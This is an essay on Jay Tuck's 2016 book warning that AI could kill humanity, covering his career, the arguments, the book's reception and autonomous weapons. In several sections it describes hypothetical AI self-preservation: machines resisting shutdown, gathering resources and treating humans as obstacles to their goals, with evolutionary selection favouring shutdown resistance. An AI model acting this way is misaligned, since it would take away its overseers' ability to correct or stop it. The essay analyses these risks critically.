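# Jay Tuck's "Evolution ohne uns": a 2016 German book warning that AI could escape human control

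## Jay Tuck and the background to the book

*Evolution ohne uns: Wird Künstliche Intelligenz uns töten?* ("Evolution without us: will artificial intelligence kill us?") is a 2016 German book for general readers by Jay Tuck, an American-born television journalist. Tuck warns that self-learning software, above all in weapons, could escape human control. He argues that a machine far more intelligent than people might treat them as an obstacle to the goals they had programmed into it, and might have the power to remove them.

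Plassen Verlag, based in the Bavarian town of Kulmbach, published *Evolution ohne uns* in 2016 as an illustrated book of 336 pages. The library catalogue lists Tuck as main author and Armin Fuhrer as co-author (*Mitautor*), but the later e-book listing and Tuck's speaking agents omit Fuhrer. Open Library, an online catalogue, dates the hardcover to 10 August 2016, based on an Amazon record, while one of the speaking agencies wrongly gives the year as 2017. Börsenmedien AG released an e-book on 18 February 2021, and its blurb also advertises an updated and expanded paperback.

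There may also be a Chinese edition. The speaker agencies London Speaker Bureau (in *Jay Tuck*) and Premium Speakers both report one, but neither names a Chinese publisher, a title or a year. They use almost the same sentence, so they probably aren't independent sources.

### A defence reporter

Tuck was born in Brooklyn in 1945, the son of a newspaper journalist, and came to Germany because of the Vietnam War. He was a recognised conscientious objector and did two years of civilian service in Hamburg. In 1971 he began freelancing there for Norddeutscher Rundfunk (NDR), one of the regional public stations that make up the ARD network. His early interviews were with entertainers, including Johnny Cash and Mick Jagger. He later worked as an investigative reporter for the programmes *Panorama* and *Monitor*, and covered both Gulf Wars as a correspondent.

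He also became a leading editor of *Tagesthemen*, ARD's late-evening news programme. His exact seniority is unclear. Speakers Associates, in *Jay Tuck*, call him Executive Producer, London Speaker Bureau call him Executive News Director, and Premium Speakers call him head of the programme. The difference doesn't affect the book's argument, but it is a reason to read the agencies' profiles with some care. Another is that London Speaker Bureau say he "launched his career" at the US Treasury, when he worked for a time as an economist there and at the Federal Trade Commission as a student.

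The best independent evidence of what Tuck is like as a reporter concerns a much older book, *High-tech espionage: how the KGB smuggles NATO's strategic secrets to Moscow* (St. Martin's Press, New York, 1986, 211 pages). It covers the illegal trade in Western electronics. Until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Eastern bloc could buy much of the technology it wanted on the open market. Western governments then tightened their export controls, and the buying went underground, directed by a KGB branch called Directorate T. Tuck reconstructed eight smuggling cases, one of which he had helped to break. Kirkus Reviews, an American trade magazine, called the book "temperate" and "meticulously researched". Publishers in London, Munich, Paris, Rome and Athens also issued editions (the agencies put the total at fourteen countries).

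That record makes Tuck a credible witness on weapons and the people who operate them. The eight smuggling cases had already happened, so a reporter could get the shipping papers and talk to the investigators. But the central danger in *Evolution ohne uns* lies in the future, and case reporting cannot establish it in the same way.

Tuck is not an AI researcher either. CSA Celebrity Speakers' profile, *Jay Tuck*, bills him as an "AI Expert" but lists journalism, television production and consulting, as do competing agencies' profiles. None of them mentions a technical degree, a computing job or published research. He can draw on decades around armed forces to describe what a drone crew does, but when he writes about whether software could outthink its makers, he is repeating what other people have told him, and his claims are only as strong as their reasons.

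### How he says he researched it

According to CSA Celebrity Speakers, Tuck spent three years on the book and interviewed drone pilots, intelligence sources, futurists and Silicon Valley specialists. If the hardcover came out in August 2016, he must have started in about 2013, before most of the public argument about dangerous AI began.

Tuck also made his case in English in a talk at TEDxHamburgSalon, *Artificial intelligence: it will kill us*. London Speaker Bureau calls it a "TED-Talk", which slightly overstates its status, because TEDx events use the TED format under licence but are organised locally and independently. The notes to the talk give a second account, in which he did research at US drone bases, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and AI research institutions.

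Very little of this has outside support. CIO's *KI*, an article in a German magazine for IT managers, includes a photograph of Tuck beside what the caption calls a "Killer-Drohne" at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The photograph is decent evidence that he got onto one base, although the picture credit is his own. The three years, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Silicon Valley interviews rest on his word and that of agencies that earn money by booking him. London Speaker Bureau also says he holds military clearances in eight countries, but does not list them.

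This is no reason to think that Tuck made any of it up, since a war correspondent of his standing could plausibly get such access and intelligence sources rarely let a reporter name them. But his interviewees are an odd mixture. They include drone pilots, who know from experience how people fly and fire a weapon from a distance, and futurists, who speculate about machines that nobody has built yet. Tuck needs an argument to get from the pilots' testimony to the futurists' forecasts, and the interviews alone cannot supply it.

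### Drones, autonomous weapons and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks thought to need intelligence. Programmers used to write its rules by hand, but today the software mostly learns from data. Given enough labelled photographs of tanks and lorries, a program can adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until it can tell the two apart, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. This is roughly what "self-learning" means. Most such systems cannot explain their decisions, a drawback mentioned in the notes to Tuck's talk. Their engineers can inspect all the numbers and still not know why the program took a particular lorry for a tank.

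Self-improvement is a bigger step than learning. An AI improves itself when it becomes more capable by changing its own code or helping to build its successor. The tank-spotting program gets better at spotting tanks, but it does not change how it learns. Some writers expect that if an AI could improve itself, each version could build a better one until they reached superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task.

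Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or steer an AI system. Superintelligence is one way this could happen, but conventional software already causes similar problems on a small scale. On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in some 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Nobody would have called the program intelligent, but it was fast and the people in charge did not understand what it was doing.

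The word "drone" probably causes the most confusion. The MQ-9 Reaper, whose crews the US Air Force trains at Holloman, is a remotely piloted drone. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, which may be thousands of kilometres away, watch video from the aircraft and fire its missiles themselves. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens.

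One comparison is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from around 1990. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor detects a hostile radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Nobody approves that particular target. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

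A book about dangerous AI in weapons has to separate the question of who decides to attack from the question of how capable the software is. The Harpy needs hardly any AI to react to radar signals of a kind its makers specified in advance. A Reaper's video might pass through very advanced image-recognition software while a human crew still makes every decision to fire. A reporter who visits a drone base can gather good material on who decides to attack, but rather little on how capable the software is.

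### The debate of 2014 to 2016

Newspapers were already discussing whether AI could escape human control when Tuck's book appeared in 2016. This was largely due to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose *Superintelligence* came out in English and German in 2014. According to the German publisher's summary of Bostrom's book, our future might depend on a machine that surpasses us in nearly every important field, just as the future of gorillas now depends on us. The summary adds that such a machine could arrive within a human lifetime, and that controlling it would be much harder than dealing with climate change.

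Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any fixed goal, even without malice, would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. The blurb for Tuck's e-book gives a short version of the same idea, in which a computer intelligence pursuing its programmed goals comes to see humans as a *Störfaktor*, a source of disruption.

Famous people soon brought the worry to a much larger public. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man worked in AI research, and some who did were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying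 about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He saw no path from the software of the day to a machine that could turn on people, so he thought the fear was premature and distracted from nearer problems such as lost jobs.

The open letter on autonomous weapons, released in July 2015 by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, had much broader support among researchers. More than a thousand people had signed it by then, including Hawking, Musk and many specialists in AI and robotics. They expected autonomous weapons to become feasible within years and feared a global arms race that would put cheap, mass-produced killing machines in the hands of terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but expressly exempted remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

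Tuck's warning draws on two fears that are easy to confuse. The signatories of this letter were mainly afraid of what people would do with weapons that followed instructions, while Bostrom was afraid of a system that no longer followed anyone's. One can accept either fear and reject the other, and evidence for the first, such as a new weapon that picks its own targets, is not automatically evidence for the second.

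German readers also had a more academic treatment of the subject. *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks"), a 2015 discussion paper co-written by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, starts from the observation that some algorithms already outperformed human experts, particularly because of better hardware. According to the paper, algorithms would increasingly optimise themselves, eventually to a superhuman level, which would probably confront society with historically unprecedented ethical challenges. This is close to Tuck's concern, but the paper's tone is much cooler and its title gives opportunities as much prominence as risks.

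In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought such a win was still about a decade away. AlphaGo first learned from records of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. This training led it to make a move in the second game that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Its engineers had not programmed that move and could not have found it themselves, but they had designed the training procedure, chosen the goal and confined the program to a single game. Tuck's hardcover came out five months after the match.

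## What the book and the TEDx talk argue

Tuck's case begins with ordinary dependence on software before turning to weapons. The English blurb for *Evolution ohne uns*, which Speakers Associates reprints, opens with the claim that people entrust more responsibility to intelligent programs every day, and its first examples are urban planning and energy supply. The German e-book blurb is much darker, describing a computer intelligence that regards humans as a *Störfaktor* (disruptive factor). Tuck therefore has to explain how a program that helps run a power grid could lead to a machine that kills people.

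The blurbs, the notes to Tuck's talk and the agencies' summaries together give an argument in six steps. The agencies write to sell lectures, so their summaries are better evidence of his themes than of his exact words.

1. People hand more and more responsibility to software. This is the opening of the English blurb, and the notes to Tuck's talk describe AI as starting to invade daily life.
2. The software learns, and eventually changes itself. The notes to the talk mention only "self-learning" AI. The stronger version, in which code writes its own successor, comes from Speakers Associates' current profile, about ten years after the book.
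3. Its makers cannot fully explain it. According to the notes, most current systems cannot explain themselves, and people may end up accepting their decisions blindly.
4. Rivals keep pushing ahead. In the notes, companies and countries compete to develop and control AI, and CSA Celebrity Speakers list a lecture on the "Great AI Race" between China and the United States. That nobody will slow down is an inference from this, though a natural one.
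5. Weapons give the software physical force. The AI Speakers Agency, another firm that takes bookings for Tuck, describe the book as an insider's account of deep-learning drones and autonomous military systems.
6. A system that surpasses people may treat them as an obstacle to its goals. This is the *Störfaktor* of the German blurb.

The danger comes from software that changes itself and doesn't need people. Opacity and rivalry weaken the obvious defences against it. If engineers could easily read a grid program's plans, they could spot a harmful one and stop it. If they can't, they have to judge the program by its behaviour, which may look fine until something goes wrong. Even if they notice something odd, they still have to switch the program off, which puts them at a disadvantage when a competitor keeps a similar one running.

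Weapons get most of the attention, but the argument probably doesn't depend on them. In December 2015, human hackers broke into the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A hostile program with the same access could presumably do as much, also without missiles. Weapons make the danger easier to picture, and Tuck knows them well, but a reader could easily conclude that keeping AI out of missiles would solve the problem.

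The bigger difficulty is the jump from learning to self-improvement. Premium Speakers advertises a lecture in which Tuck describes trading software that learns more with every transaction. Like the tank-spotting program, it may get better at its job without changing how it learns. The last step of the argument depends on later versions of software becoming more capable than people at nearly everything, which does not follow from software being able to learn.

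### What "evolution without us" means

In biology, evolution requires variation, inheritance and selection. Animals differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave more young if they cope better. Software has rough counterparts, since a new version keeps most of the old code, changes some of it and replaces the old version if it works better. The comparison is much older than Tuck's book. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, that people were building their own successors.

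Butler's machines still needed humans to build them. Tuck's "without us" seems to remove that need, and it probably has two meanings. If code writes its own next version, development no longer needs human programmers. If the resulting machine then gets rid of people, development continues after they are gone. The subtitle's question about killing suggests the second meaning, but Tuck's argument for it depends on the first.

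The evolutionary picture also suggests a different source of danger from the one in the German blurb. Animals fight for their lives because ancestors that did so left more offspring. Programs have no such ancestry, but if companies kept whichever version was hardest to abandon, a tendency to resist shutdown could spread without anyone intending it. The blurb's *Störfaktor* machine would be dangerous without any such history, because people obstruct its goal. Writing that goal more carefully might make the machine safe, but it would help much less if selection gradually overrode what the programmers wanted.

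### Traders, tractors and drone crews

Tuck's most detailed examples concern machines already in use. Many come from his current lectures, and some involve the Covid-19 pandemic or the fighting in Ukraine after 2022, so they cannot have been in the 2016 book. They still show how he uses evidence.

According to Premium Speakers' summary, Tuck's stock-market lecture describes software that monitors millions of deals in real time, combines factors as different as a typhoon off Japan and a new union leader in Chile's copper mines, and calculates trades in microseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, so nobody can approve such trades one at a time, though people can set limits beforehand and step in afterwards. This is probably his best support for the claim about responsibility, because it shows people giving up control for an ordinary commercial reason.

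Other examples are positive. LettuceBot, a machine that farmers tow behind a tractor, examines each plant and treats only those that need it. According to the speakers' agency Premium Speakers, the manufacturer estimates that this could cut the use of dangerous substances to a thousandth. Another example is BlueDot, a small Canadian data company that warned its clients of the Covid-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, the same day that the World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the first reports from Wuhan. The agency says in its summary of Tuck's health lecture that the company detected the outbreak four weeks before the WHO, but this is true only if the WHO's date is taken as 30 January, when it declared an international emergency.

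Tuck's lecture on policing includes a case that fits poorly with his argument. A journalist used facial-recognition software to identify Daniela Klette, a fugitive member of the Red Army Faction, a West German left-wing terrorist group. Premium Speakers adds that German law does not let the police use that software. Restraint is easier for the police than for an army, because they have no foreign rival about to overtake them. But the case does suggest that governments sometimes choose not to hand work to software, even when it apparently works.

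Tuck also draws support from interviews. A drone pilot can explain how much of the flying the software does and when a person takes over, and an intelligence source may know about weapons the public doesn't know about. The AI Speakers Agency credits his lectures with "exclusive access to classified intelligence", a claim readers can't check. It also mentions a period in IT consulting and some software for media companies. This is more computing experience than the other agencies list, but it reveals little about his knowledge of machine learning.

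None of this evidence directly supports the last step of Tuck's argument. No superintelligence existed for him to film, so he has to extrapolate from the machines he did see.

### From a Reaper to a machine that kills us

The Reaper drone of 2016 was still far from what that extrapolation predicts. Its autopilot could hold a course, and if the satellite link failed, the aircraft followed a route the crew had loaded in advance. People did most of the other work. One crew near the runway took off and landed by hand, a second flew the mission from far away, and analysts studied the video. To fire a laser-guided missile, the pilot pulled a trigger while the sensor operator kept a laser on the target.

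The AI Speakers Agency's summary moves from drones to AI that could determine the outcome of future wars. For a Reaper to become an autonomous weapon, its software would have to recognise targets well enough, and a commander would have to let it fire without human approval. American policy since November 2012 had required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not oblige a person to approve every shot.

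Software can also contribute to a military decision without making it. According to Premium Speakers, Tuck describes in a current lecture on warfare how comparing new aerial photographs of Gaza with older ones reveals where people are digging tunnels. Software of this kind suggests where to look, and a person decides whether to bomb the site. Speakers Associates describes the same arrangement more generally, writing that software now nominates targets.

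However, a person's approval can become a formality. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The soldiers made the final decision, but they had little to go on except the computer's mistake. Cases like this are a good reason to take seriously the question in the notes to Tuck's talk about whether people will accept AI's decisions blindly.

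Even a fully autonomous Reaper could not come close to killing "us". It would carry a few missiles and fly for about a day before it needed people to refuel and rearm it, and they could stop it by leaving it on the ground. Software that controlled thousands of aircraft would be far more dangerous, but to threaten humanity as a whole it would need a goal that people obstruct and a way to keep itself supplied after they turned against it. Better target recognition provides neither, but a superintelligence might have both, so Tuck needs superintelligence as a separate premise.

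### "Will it?" and "it will"

The talk sounds much more certain than the book. The book's subtitle is a question about whether AI will kill us, while the talk's title is a statement that it will. The AI Speakers Agency misquotes the talk's title as the even stronger "It Will Kill Us All". Other titles are milder. The website IslamiCity carries the talk, dated 31 January 2017, as *Artificial Intelligence: Will It Kill Us?*, and the Dutch title is *Wie overleeft AI?* ("Who will survive AI?").

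The notes to the talk don't fit its title very well either. They call on people to consider how and when they want to use AI, and suggest that humans would rather work with a self-learning AI than for it. This advice makes sense only if people still have a choice. Perhaps the title was chosen mainly to attract an audience.

An argument with six steps can't easily support the unqualified claim that AI will kill us. If a reader gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent is only illustrative, and some steps, such as the claim that engineers cannot fully explain their systems, deserve a much higher figure. But even a 26 per cent chance that AI will kill us would be appalling. Tuck could give up the certainty and still have every reason to warn people, so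 asking whether AI will kill us, as the book does, suits his argument better than asserting it, as the talk does.

The book and the talk also differ somewhat in emphasis. The book's English blurb starts with cities and energy, while the notes to the talk start with competition between companies and countries. The talk probably also gives more weight to what an audience can see. According to CSA Celebrity Speakers, Tuck accompanies his talks with exclusive video and photographs. Film can show a drone in flight but not a program coming to regard people as an obstacle, so an audience might see vivid evidence of what machines can do and hardly any of why one would turn against its makers.

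### What Tuck wants people to do

The notes to the talk call on people to decide how and when to use AI, but propose no ban, law or technical safeguard. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, by contrast, made a specific demand. Tuck's current lectures, as Speakers Associates describes them, are more practical. In them, he encourages company boards to find out where people no longer review the software's decisions, and what a bank or a hospital can still control.

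A hospital could act on this right away by listing the decisions its software makes, naming a doctor with the authority to overrule each one, and counting how often that happens. If the doctors overruled nothing for a year, either the software was excellent or nobody was checking its decisions.

Checks of this sort do little about the race between rivals. If the others won't slow down, a cautious company mostly loses business to them, and a cautious country may fear losing a war. Rivals would need an agreement that binds everyone and a way to catch cheats, which is hard. Tuck has reported on how the KGB's smugglers got round Western export controls on electronics, and software is much easier to copy than a computer is to smuggle.

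Tuck's account of the race is in tension with his conclusion. A government races because it expects to gain something by winning. If it believed that the winner's AI would kill the winner too, it would have no reason to hurry and good reason to want its rivals to stop. The race can therefore continue only while the people running it doubt his conclusion or expect to control what they build. If so, persuading them of the danger is a way to stop the race, and a frightening book for general readers is a reasonable place to start.

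## How the book and the talk were received

*Evolution ohne uns* seems to have had few reviews. Most of the known coverage appeared in trade, professional and local magazines, and only one item is clearly a review of the book. The talk reached a much larger audience. Tuck's agencies say it has had more than five million views.

### Reviews and interviews

CIO headlined its article "Wird sie uns eines Tages töten?" ("Will it kill us one day?"), which is nearly the book's subtitle. The article's picture page has no byline or date, so it is unclear whether the magazine's staff or Tuck himself wrote the piece. He probably supplied some of the material, since the picture credit is his. The headline suggests that an editor expected his question to interest IT managers, but it isn't evidence of what anyone at the magazine thought of his answer.

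Premium Speakers has the longest list of coverage. Its 2016 entries are *Der Aktionär*, a magazine for private investors, and *Diplomatisches Magazin*. Its 2017 entries are *Der Kriminalist*, the magazine of an association of German detectives, and a book review in *Java Spektrum*, a magazine for programmers. An interview headed "Trends" and an item called "Antoch the Review" date from 2019. The undated items include an interview with the *Duvenstedter Kreisel*, a local Hamburg magazine, and a piece entitled "Fluch oder Segen" ("Curse or blessing"). The list also includes a *Playboy* report on the G20 summit, which obviously has little to do with the book, and the same may be true of some other items.

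The agency lists titles but doesn't report what the reviewers concluded. The *Java Spektrum* review would be the most useful, because programmers are well placed to judge whether Tuck describes self-learning software correctly. *Der Aktionär* is less useful because it belongs to Börsenmedien AG, the company behind Plassen Verlag, so its article counts as promotion unless it turns out to be critical.

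The list includes no national newspaper or public radio station. An agency would hardly leave out a good review in *Die Zeit* or the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, so there probably wasn't one. This is a little surprising, since Tuck was a former editor of *Tagesthemen* with plenty of press contacts. Perhaps the question was no longer new enough. Manuela Lenzen (2016), in *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, had already asked readers of the magazine *Psychologie Heute* that January whether artificial intelligences would one day surpass people, break free of them and develop on their own.

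The agencies quote praise from organisations that heard Tuck speak, and the same five testimonials appear on several of their websites. Hamburg@Work, a local business network, found him "extremely entertaining, extremely competent", and the fund manager Aramea reported that its investors had enjoyed the humour. The High-Tech Press Club promised "shocking surprises on humanity's chances in the age of AI". The AI Speakers Agency also gives an average client rating of 9.2, but does not say how many clients rated him. The praise and the rating are decent evidence that he is a good speaker, but nobody quoted discusses whether his argument is right.

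### Was it a bestseller?

The agency Speakers Associates calls *Evolution ohne uns* both "a German technology bestseller" and "a sustained bestseller in Germany". Other agencies simply call it a bestseller. None of the agencies gives a sales figure, a chart position or the name of a bestseller list.

Germany's most important bestseller list is the one in *Der Spiegel*, and publishers usually mention a place on it on the book's cover. A "technology bestseller" could be a much smaller success, such as a high rank in one category of an online bookshop, where a few hundred sales in a good week may be enough. The agencies also use the word rather loosely. London Speaker Bureau calls Tuck's later book on the war in Ukraine a bestseller in one version of its profile but not in another.

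At least four agencies say that the German defence ministry bought 10,000 copies of *Evolution ohne uns* for the armed forces. Their wording is so similar that they probably all used the same text, perhaps one by Tuck himself. No known statement from the ministry or the publisher confirms the purchase. CSA Celebrity Speakers' profile of Tuck, which dates from when this was still his "current book", mentions neither the purchase nor bestseller status, although both would have helped to promote him.

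The purchase is still plausible. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had roughly 177,000 soldiers at the end of 2016, so 10,000 copies would have been about one for every eighteen soldiers. Tuck also had contacts there. Champions Speakers lists the "Officers Academy of the German Army in Hamburg", presumably the Bundeswehr's staff college in that city, among his clients. An order of that size would be very large for a German non-fiction book and might account for much of its total sales. If so, the claim that the book was a bestseller may rest largely on the ministry's reported purchase.

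Speakers Associates go further and infer that the German defence establishment treats Tuck's view of AI as "a serious internal reference". That doesn't follow, even if the ministry did buy the books, because an army may hand out a provocative book to start a discussion without adopting its view as policy.

London Speaker Bureau tells similar stories about Tuck's older books. It says that German federal prosecutors acquired the first copies of *High-tech espionage*, and that the Soviet ambassador tried to have its successor, *Direktorat T*, banned in Germany. Foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher supposedly replied that Germany does not ban books. These stories may well be true, but agencies have clearly used official interest to promote Tuck, so it would be good to have a second source for the 10,000 copies.

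### Five million views

The talk's success is better established, but the exact date of the TEDxHamburgSalon event is unclear. The video seems to have gone online on 31 January 2017, the publication date IslamiCity gives in its repost, so the event must have taken place by then.

CSA Celebrity Speakers put the video's audience at one and a half million. Later profiles, including one that Premium Speakers created in March 2025 and last changed in October 2026, put it at more than five million. The two figures could both be right, since a popular video can keep gaining views for years. Some of the growth may have come after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many people first became curious about AI, but we can't tell from undated totals.

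The view count overstates how many people heard the whole talk, because some people watch a video twice and many leave early. A-Speakers nevertheless treats views and viewers as the same. Even if only one view in ten came from someone who watched to the end, about half a million people heard the whole talk, fifty times the number of books in the supposed ministry order. Most people who know Tuck's argument have therefore probably met it as the statement "it will kill us" rather than as the more careful question on the book's cover.

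The TED name must have helped. London Speaker Bureau, Premium Speakers, A-Speakers and Champions Speakers all call it a TED talk, and Champions Speakers add that Tuck was "invited to deliver" it. The invitation presumably came from the Hamburg organisers, not TED. The label matters because viewers may assume TED's staff checked a claim this large.

Other websites with very different audiences also shared the video of Tuck's talk. They included IslamiCity, which serves Muslim readers; the video platform of Utah Gun Exchange, an American site for trading guns; and the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. All three reprinted the organisers' description without adding any comment. IslamiCity's copy had only 1,169 views, so reposts like these can't explain the talk's millions of views.

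### What German specialists thought

No leading German AI researcher is known to have answered Tuck directly. The closest thing to a reply is an interview that the German trade weekly Computerwoche published in 2015, a year before the book. In it, Wolfgang Wahlster, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), dismissed the claim that AI could make itself independent and threaten humanity as science fiction.

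Wahlster also complained that popular writers with no standing in the research community repeatedly raised exaggerated expectations of particular technologies. He said they had done this with neural networks, later with expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and now with machine learning. In the United States, disappointment had led to "AI winters", periods when research funding collapsed. Wahlster was not talking about Tuck, whose book came out more than a year later. The only such author discussed by name in the interview was the American futurist Ray Kurzweil.

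The description would have fitted Tuck, who has no research record in AI. But a journalist can repeat a sound argument, so the complaint is mainly a reason to check his sources. Wahlster's technical objection is more important. He said that machines were still below preschool level in everyday intelligence, had very little common sense, and could not teach a child to ride a bicycle. He also saw no sign in the software of the day of a superintelligence building itself up. These points describe the AI of 2015. To show that AI could never escape control, he would also have needed to explain why its limits would last, and he didn't really do so.

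Wahlster and Tuck largely agree on several nearer-term dangers. Wahlster warned that large AI systems nearly always contain programming errors, that their complexity can hide the effects of a cyberattack, and that terrorists could misuse them. He accepted that nobody can follow in detail how a program learns from terabytes of data, so he wanted self-learning systems to include a component that explains their recommendations in terms a person can understand.

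His example was a nuclear power plant where a self-learning system recommends an emergency shutdown. The operator must be able to ask why and should not carry out the shutdown if the explanation makes no sense. The example is awkward, because an operator who ignores a correct warning could cause the accident. But he shares the worry in the notes to Tuck's talk that people will accept a machine's decisions blindly. He and Tuck disagree about whether such a machine could ever become capable enough to resist being switched off.

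Not everyone in Germany shared Wahlster's view. The discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz*, also from 2015, predicted that algorithms would optimise themselves to a superhuman level. Karl Olsberg had also presented an evolutionary version of the fear in a popular German book before Tuck did. In *Schöpfung außer Kontrolle* ("Creation out of control", 2010), he argued that technology develops by the same evolutionary principle as life, and that people might be helping machines come to power.

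Olsberg is the pen name of Karl von Wendt, a novelist who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI in 1988 and later founded several companies. In a March 2024 interview with Reinhard Heil for a German journal of technology assessment, he said that AI risk was high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain but hardly taken seriously in Germany. Heil objected that the German Ethics Council and others had studied the risks of AI intensively, but agreed that uncontrollable AI got less attention. Olsberg replied that he had meant those grave, even existential, risks.

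Olsberg campaigns on the issue, so he may be quick to see his country as complacent. But if he was even roughly right, Tuck's book had had little effect in seven and a half years, however many copies it sold. People can buy a frightening book or applaud a talk like Tuck's and still treat the subject as entertainment.

Olsberg also argued, like Bostrom, that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, though he did not think the chatbots of early 2024 made the long-term plans this would require. He wanted companies to focus on specialised systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and to hold back from general ones until they knew how to control them. This proposal is much more specific than Tuck's call for people to think about how they use AI.

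According to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026), guests on Markus Lanz's television talk show argued about the risks of AI in October 2026, among them Hans Uszkoreit, a language-technology researcher who spent much of his career at the DFKI. Some scepticism remained. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), an interview from late September, the neuroinformatics researcher Christoph von der Malsburg described current AI as only a dangerous toy in human hands. He argued that machines cannot develop real autonomy without being rooted in a physical and social environment.

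### From killer machines to the war in Ukraine

Premium Speakers give the title of Tuck's next book as *KI und der moderne Krieg: Wie künstliche Intelligenz die russische Armee besiegen kann* ("AI and modern war: how artificial intelligence can defeat the Russian army") and say he did his research on the battlefields of Ukraine. Econ Verlag published it in 2023, according to London Speaker Bureau, although Celebrity Speakers give the year as 2024.

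In 2016 Tuck had asked whether AI would kill "us", but his later book explained how it could help one side win a war, which assumes that side stays in control of it. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Ukraine could gain from better drones today even if far more capable systems later escaped everyone's control. But a reader who took the first book's warning about rival powers seriously might wonder whether the second encourages the race between them.

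He has meanwhile continued to lecture often, and his clients include private banks, police forces, armed forces and the World Bank. Some of his police lectures are closed to the public, and Premium Speakers warns that the audience needs government identification. He has also lectured on health and farming. His health lecture, "Saving Lives by the Millions", describes software that finds early signs of disease in a patient's retina. For the farming lecture, the agency predicts that the pesticide industry will resist precise spraying.

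The emphasis has moved since the older CSA profile, which lists "Artificial Intelligence – Humanity's Most Serious Challenge" and "How Dangerous is Autonomous AI?" as its first two topics and medicine as its fourth. The 2026 profile from Celebrity Speakers uses the same slogan for Tuck but includes neither of those titles. It starts with health and goes on to war, farming, policing and quantum computing.

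This probably reflects a change in what customers want more than a change in Tuck's views. A hospital or a farmers' association has little reason to book an hour-long talk on human extinction, and Tuck was already lecturing on the benefits of AI in medicine while promoting *Evolution ohne uns*. Celebrity Speakers still advertise him as a speaker on "the threat of AI", and the AI Speakers Agency call him "unwavering" in the view that AI is humanity's most pressing challenge. Tuck is not known to have withdrawn his claim that AI will kill us.

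## How the main claims stand against the evidence

Much of Tuck's case depends on the claims that weapons are moving beyond human decision, that software is starting to rewrite itself and act against its makers' wishes, and that evolution favours machines over people. The claim about weapons can be checked against battlefield reports and official rules, and the one about software against companies' own figures and incident reports. The claim about evolution is a theoretical argument, so it is more useful to examine the assumptions it requires.

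### Who decides to fire

In October 2016, two months after Tuck's hardcover came out, US deputy defense secretary Robert Work told *The New York Times* that "there will always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. Perlongo (2016) reposted the remark on the website Robohub in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*. Work's statement went further than the Pentagon's rule, Directive 3000.09, which since 2012 has required only "appropriate" human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can comply by studying the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

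The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and three before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The military must also retest a weapon if machine learning changes how it operates, a requirement that bears directly on Tuck's fear of self-learning weapons. A drone that kept learning between missions would need repeated retesting, which is a good reason to freeze its software before use.

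The war in Ukraine shows why it matters whether software steers a weapon or chooses its target. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which Russian jamming often breaks just before the drone reaches its target. Many Ukrainian drones now carry autonomous navigation software for this last stretch. The pilot still chooses the target, such as a tank, and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

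Target recognition goes further, because the software finds the tank in the video and labels it. A person may still have to confirm the attack, and the software takes over the decision to fire only if it attacks the target without that confirmation.

Some drones have probably attacked targets without a person confirming the attack. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. But a manufacturer has a reason to boast, and outsiders can hardly check, because the wreck of a drone looks the same whether or not a person confirmed the attack. A UN panel met the same difficulty in 2021. It reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone able to attack without a data link, but did not establish that the drone had killed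 anyone while choosing its own target.

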